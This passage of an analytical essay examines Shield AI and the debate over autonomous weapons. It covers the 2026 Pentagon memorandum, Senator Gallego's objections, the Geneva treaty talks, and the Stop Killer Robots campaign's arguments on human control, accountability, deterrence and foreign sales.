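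Although the memorandum allows some safeguards to be dropped, it also requires AI systems to be reliable, controllable and rigorously tested. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Nobody can do that with a munition that has lost its communications link. If the Pentagon applied this definition literally to weapons, the new rules would be stricter for Shield AI's products than the 2023 text. I would not expect that from a memorandum meant to speed up adoption. The memorandum does not mention human judgment over the use of force.

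The 90 days ran out on September 3, 2026. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text by early December, so the 2023 version remains the latest public one. Shield AI's view of the revision is unclear. In his 2023 statement, Brandon asked senators to include "appropriate regulatory waivers" for national security AI and warned that the country would fail if it adopted AI pilots too slowly. He also said that validating the technology was paramount, particularly for strikes. He would presumably welcome faster approvals, but his statement does not show whether he would accept a lower standard of human judgment.

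Within a week, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine combat veteran, objected to the deadline in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) feared that a hasty revision would weaken the reviews and lead to mistaken attacks on American troops, allies or civilians, though he did not oppose autonomous weapons as such. He added that an adversary might deliberately cause such an incident by manipulating a weapon that the Pentagon had fielded too soon. If the victims lived in a country that hosts American forces, its government might close its bases or airspace to them. This is a good objection to relying on quick repairs, since the United States might still lose access to the base even if engineers corrected the software the next day.

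Gallego asked how the Pentagon would guard against such manipulation, whether it had briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory, and whether its new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff assigned to preventing civilian harm. He wanted answers by June 26.

The memorandum also makes it riskier for a supplier to impose its own limits. Agencies must ensure that no company can block or disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although they can grant waivers of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) described this as an order to drop AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Shield AI could still propose an X-BAT that doesn't fire when it loses contact,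 and the Pentagon could agree to buy it. But if the company tried to enforce such a rule after delivery against the Pentagon's wishes, it could lose its contracts.

Congress could make some of the safeguards harder to remove by writing them into law. A Senate defense bill would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety testing with Congress, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The House version is less extensive, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* described the new rules' final passage as uncertain. The Senate bill also refers to human judgment but, as NOTUS noted, does not specify what that judgment would involve.

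## The case for banning autonomous weapons and Shield AI's replies

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of nongovernmental organizations founded in 2012, leads the campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons. By the end of 2025 it had more than 300 member groups working in over 70 countries, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. Ryan Tseng does not appear to have debated the campaign in public, and when CSIS raised the argument over AI in warfare with him, he talked about the technology. Shield AI's side therefore comes from Carlson's 2023 essay and Brandon Tseng's interviews. Carlson thought "Killer Robots" was a phrase that "gathers views and clicks", though he granted that the concerns behind it were sincere.

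### What the campaign wants

In *Our policies*, Stop Killer Robots proposes a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that people cannot keep under meaningful human control. It would also ban those that use sensors to target human beings, however closely someone controls them. Other autonomous weapons would stay legal, subject to rules on their design and use.

Meaningful human control requires that a person can judge the effects of an attack, morally and legally, and is responsible for them. In its *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* (2024), Stop Killer Robots wrote that the user must understand how the weapon works and the environment it will operate in, and must be able to limit it in time and space. The group added that the weapon must be predictable and reliable, and that the user should be able to explain afterwards what it did. Human Rights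 Watch, in *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), suggested that the rules could also cover the types of target and the operator's ability to intervene.

None of this necessarily requires a person to approve each strike. An officer might well meet the standard by sending a munition to destroy any launcher it finds in one valley within an hour, knowing that the civilians have left. But nobody could foresee what the munition would come across if it had a day to search a whole province. Directive 3000.09 might allow both missions. The treaty would also ban a weapon that could change its own search area or type of target in flight without a person's approval. An X-BAT that lost its link and kept to its last instructions would not break that particular rule.

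### The 2026 talks in Geneva

Governments have mostly discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. It works by consensus, so any one country can block a decision. In September 2026, a group of government experts finished three years of work with a report that had been "significantly watered down", according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). The next month, 163 states backed a resolution on autonomous weapons in a committee of the UN General Assembly, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Latest news*.

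At the convention's review conference in November, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiations on a rulebook. Midway through the week, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). That is far more than the roughly 30 countries the Congressional Research Service lists as calling for a ban, probably because many governments want rules without outlawing the weapons altogether.

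Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". Løvold (2026), who writes for an advocacy group that supports a treaty, described in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the text shrank overnight. A proposed "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. By 3:30 on Saturday morning, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. The United States also opposed a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, according to a Swissinfo report quoted by Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

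The countries now have until 2028 to work out an agreement that may or may not bind them. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Half empty seems more accurate, since Russia or the United States can still veto the result. Supporters could turn to the General Assembly, where no country has a veto, but a treaty made there would bind only the countries that joined it.

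### Should a machine decide to kill a person?

Human Rights Watch objects that a machine cannot understand the value of the life it takes and reduces its victims to data points. More accurate software would not answer this objection. Stop Killer Robots, in *Problems with autonomous weapons*, adds that software that sorts people by labels tends to reproduce the prejudices in its data.

Brandon Tseng accepts the premise, since he says that the decision to use lethal force is entirely human. Carlson did not discuss dignity, but his comparison of autonomous weapons with the Hellfire missiles he used to fire suggests the reply that a Hellfire doesn't understand the value of a life either. The campaign can answer that a pilot aimed the Hellfire at somebody, whereas an autonomous weapon may pick out a person whom nobody ever considered.

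But an artillery crew that shells a map reference doesn't consider each victim individually either. If an autonomous weapon killed half as many civilians as the shells would have, banning it for the sake of dignity would lead to more civilian deaths. The argument from dignity is therefore weak on its own against a weapon that demonstrably spares civilians. The practical case for banning weapons that target people is stronger, because telling a fighter from a farmer is much harder than telling a missile launcher from a truck.

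Such a ban might have little effect on Shield AI's business. The targets it has discussed in public are mainly air defenses, ships and aircraft, so it could promise never to supply software that selects people as targets, though it does not seem to have done so. The promise would protect soldiers on foot more than soldiers in vehicles, since a drone that destroys a launcher also kills the crew.

### Who answers for a mistake?

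If a munition destroys a civilian truck by mistake, the officer who launched it may have been unable to foresee the error. Stop Killer Robots considers it unjust to hold people liable for what a weapon does beyond their effective control. Human Rights Watch sees obstacles to both prosecuting operators and suing developers, and concludes that victims could have nobody to hold responsible.

Carlson's experience as a pilot offers a partial answer. A Hellfire he launched sometimes had a "mind of its own", as he put it, but the missiles missed at rates he expected from earlier testing, and he chose launch trajectories that kept the risk to civilians small. By the same reasoning, an officer who knows that the software mistakes one truck in twenty for a launcher, and sends a hundred munitions anyway, is responsible for the trucks hit by mistake. A known failure rate makes it easier to hold someone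 responsible, even if nobody could have predicted which trucks the software would misidentify.

The comparison fails because the autonomous munition can make mistakes over a much larger area. If a missile that misses still lands within 50 meters of its aim point, it lands somewhere in less than a hundredth of a square kilometer, which the pilot can look at before firing. A munition that searches for launchers within ten kilometers could make its mistake anywhere in about 314 square kilometers, an area 40,000 times as large. The officer can shrink that area, and both Carlson and the campaign want officers to have that option.

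The officer also needs to know the failure rate. If the testers measured it in a desert but the officer sends the weapon into a town, the officer has an honest excuse and the victims' families have no one to blame. This gap would narrow if suppliers had to state the conditions under which they measured each failure rate, and commanders had to record why they thought the rate applied.

### Judgment and the law of war

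The law of war requires attackers to distinguish between civilians and combatants and to keep any risk to civilians proportionate to the military need for the attack. Carlson argued that these rules already govern every weapon, autonomous or not, and that the "ultimate ethical safeguard" is therefore existing law rather than a new policy. Human Rights Watch replies that machines lack the human judgment needed to weigh proportionality.

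Both could be right. Carlson doesn't need the software to weigh anything if the officer has done so before launch. But that judgment goes out of date. A munition might correctly identify a launcher that has parked beside a clinic since the officer gave the order. Whether the attack is lawful would then depend on how many patients are inside and what the launcher is about to do. Programmers could add a rule against attacking near buildings, but that rule might prevent an attack on a launcher about to fire on a city. Carlson's argument therefore works best for short flights over small areas that someone has watched closely. The campaign similarly says that context becomes harder to predict over a wider area or a longer time.

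He also argued that giving up recognition software for the sake of human control would be like removing the laser guidance kit from a Hellfire and asking the pilot to do all the aiming. The operator would have fewer tools, and "civilians are likely to pay the price". But laser guidance steers a missile to a point that a person has chosen, and removing it only makes the person hit the target less often, whereas software that searches for targets takes over part of the choice.

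The analogy better suits Carlson's own example, a munition that strikes one location only if it confirms that a military vehicle is there. The treaty would probably allow that weapon, since it strikes a fixed location and its target is a vehicle. So he has a good argument against banning all autonomous weapons, but the campaign doesn't propose that. He wants people to be able to "rely on, understand, and control" their weapons, which is close to the campaign's own list of what a user needs. They disagree about whether new international law should forbid weapons that don't meet those requirements.

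### When the enemy adapts

Carlson expected autonomous weapons to fail "occasionally and probabilistically", as missiles do. Testing can measure how often software makes mistakes under test conditions, but an enemy has good reason to create different ones.

In the earlier example of 100 crossroads, 10 have a launcher and the other 90 each have a civilian truck. If the software recognizes 95 percent of launchers and mistakes 5 percent of trucks for launchers, munitions sent to all the crossroads would destroy nine or ten launchers and four or five trucks. If the enemy then hides nine of the launchers in barns, the software is just as accurate, but the munitions would destroy about one launcher and the same four or five trucks. More than four-fifths of the vehicles hit would be civilian, and the officer could not have foreseen this from the test results, even though they were correct.

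The enemy can also make the software less accurate. If it mounts launchers on ordinary cargo trucks, engineers may retrain the software to classify more cargo trucks as launchers, and more drivers will die. Copies of the same software also share weaknesses, so a disguise that works against one drone may work against all 1,000 drones running it. If each drone instead had an independent 5 percent chance of a mistake, a commander could expect about 50 mistakes and would almost never see more than 75.

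Carlson could fairly reply that enemies adapt to every weapon, as they did to GPS-guided munitions by jamming them. Directive 3000.09 calls for tests against adversaries who adapt, and designers can make a weapon break off its attack when its sensor data doesn't match its training data. Such a weapon would fail safely more often, though an enemy could then protect its launchers by making them look unfamiliar. Carlson can then claim only that the failure rate is predictable until the enemy finds a new way to fool the weapon, which is weaker than his original claim. After that, someone has to notice that the rate has changed, which is difficult when, as Ryan told CSIS, Ukrainian forces often don't know what effect their drones have had.

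### Cheap weapons and deterrence

Stop Killer Robots fears that governments will go to war more readily if they can send machines in place of troops. It points out that states have already used armed drones in situations where they would not have used lethal force before. It also cites scientists who warn that autonomous weapons need no costly or rare materials, so manufacturers could mass-produce them and armed groups might acquire them.

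Brandon Tseng's own figures support the point about cost. He told Masters of Scale that two engineers using Shield AI's software tools can now get an AI pilot flying on a one-way attack drone in less than two weeks. Four years earlier, he said, the job would have taken 150 engineers 18 months. The total work has fallen from 2,700 engineer-months to less than one.

Carlson replies that automation saves soldiers' lives. He recalled two pilots whom his unit sent home early from Afghanistan, "one to a trauma center and one in a body bag", and thought machines could fly missions like their last ones. The campaign finds the wish to protect troops understandable, but warns that easier wars shift more of the harm onto civilians. Saving soldiers' lives is a good reason to automate flight but a poor reason to automate the choice of targets, because a pilot who stays on the ground is safe whether or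 not the aircraft waits for permission to fire.

Brandon argues that large numbers of drones prevent wars, and he expects AI and autonomy to be the most important non-nuclear deterrent for the next hundred years. If Ukraine had put even hundreds of thousands of drones on its border a week before the invasion, he said, "I promise you that Putin would not have invaded." Nobody can test that claim. Cheap drones might well make a country harder to conquer, but an invader can buy them too.

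Even if he is right, deterrence justifies only some uses of autonomy. A defender needs drones that keep working when the invader jams them. On an invasion route, the defender knows the ground, can evacuate civilians and can restrict the drones to attacking armored vehicles within a few kilometers of the border. The campaign's proposed rules might permit this use. Deterrence gives much less reason to let aircraft hunt for targets across a populated province.

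In its warnings about an arms race, the campaign also mentions the danger of starting a war by accident. If two rivals had each set thousands of drones to attack whatever crossed a border, one navigation fault like the V-BAT's in Ukraine might start the shooting. A human who had to approve the first shot would at least have time to ask whether the aircraft was off course.

### China and the claim of inevitability

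Brandon warns that China innovates very quickly and could eventually overtake the United States in military AI. He has not concluded that human control would cause American weapons to lose to Chinese weapons that could attack without waiting for a person. He told Masters of Scale that human control of lethal decisions is American and NATO policy, and that even America's adversaries claim to want it.

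If everyone wants the same rule, it should be fairly easy to write into a treaty, yet both the United States and Russia resisted in Geneva. A government could reasonably refuse because a rival might sign the treaty and cheat. Inspectors can count missiles, but they would struggle to tell whether a drone's software waits for approval, especially if a rival could change it overnight. This is a serious problem for any treaty, but a weaker argument against limits that a country adopts for its own sake, to avoid killing civilians or its own troops.

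Carlson called the weaponization of autonomous systems inevitable, and cited the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile as proof that it had already happened. He was right that some autonomy in weapons will remain, and the campaign accepts this in its plan to regulate many such weapons. But an old missile that searched for and attacked warships at sea doesn't show that armies must let drones do the same to trucks near towns. Governments have also restricted weapons they knew how to make. In 1995 they added a ban on blinding lasers to the same convention they met under in November.

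Blinding lasers were probably easier to give up because armies had better ways of winning battles. Autonomous weapons are more useful, so the comparison is not very encouraging. Still, Carlson concluded that an ethical framework was essential because the weapons were inevitable, and he did not suggest that any limit would be futile. If the weapons are coming anyway, there is more reason to decide what they may attack.

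### Foreign customers

Brandon says about two-thirds of Shield AI's revenue comes from abroad. Directive 3000.09 does not bind foreign forces, even when they fly the same aircraft with the same software.

Privacy International's *Dual-use tech*, a profile of the company written with the research group Corporate Watch, names some of these customers. The Dutch and Japanese defense ministries have bought V-BATs for maritime intelligence, and the Greek military acquired four for border surveillance. Frontex, the European border agency, tried the aircraft in 2025. A treaty on autonomous weapons would not stop these uses, because surveillance does not give a machine the decision to kill. Critics of border surveillance have other grounds for concern.

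The Israeli military has reportedly used the Nova 2, an indoor quadcopter, in close-quarters combat and hostage rescues, and has reportedly sought V-BATs. When Masters of Scale host Bob Safian said to Brandon that Israel had used Shield AI's technology in Gaza, Brandon described the company's original vision and did not address Gaza. The reports do not show that Shield AI's software selected anyone to be attacked. But a quadcopter that finds people in a building can contribute to a killing even if a soldier makes the decision. Partly for this reason, Stop Killer Robots widened its work in 2025 to include AI systems that help people choose targets.

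A colleague of Safian's wanted to know how much the company monitors whether customers use its products for a "just mission". Brandon answered that the State Department governs exports and that allies may withhold their mission data. He acknowledged that customers have different values, justice systems and laws, but thought it better for them to align with the United States, which could influence them over time, than with China, Iran or Russia.

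This is a reasonable argument for selling to imperfect allies, and a company probably shouldn't run its own foreign policy. But an export license mainly determines who may buy a weapon. Officials can attach conditions, though someone still has to check whether the customer obeys them, which is hard without the customer's mission data. Shield AI would also have less evidence about the failure rates on which Carlson's case depends.

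Shield AI has more room to set its own terms abroad than at home. The White House's June 2026 memorandum discourages suppliers from restricting systems that American forces depend on, but it is addressed to American agencies. The company could leave autonomous target selection out of the versions it exports, or require customers to report suspected civilian deaths. Some customers would refuse, and might buy from a competitor. Brandon told Safian that he had never disagreed with the State Department about a customer. He said a large disagreement would be "something we could take a look at", but he didn't expect one.
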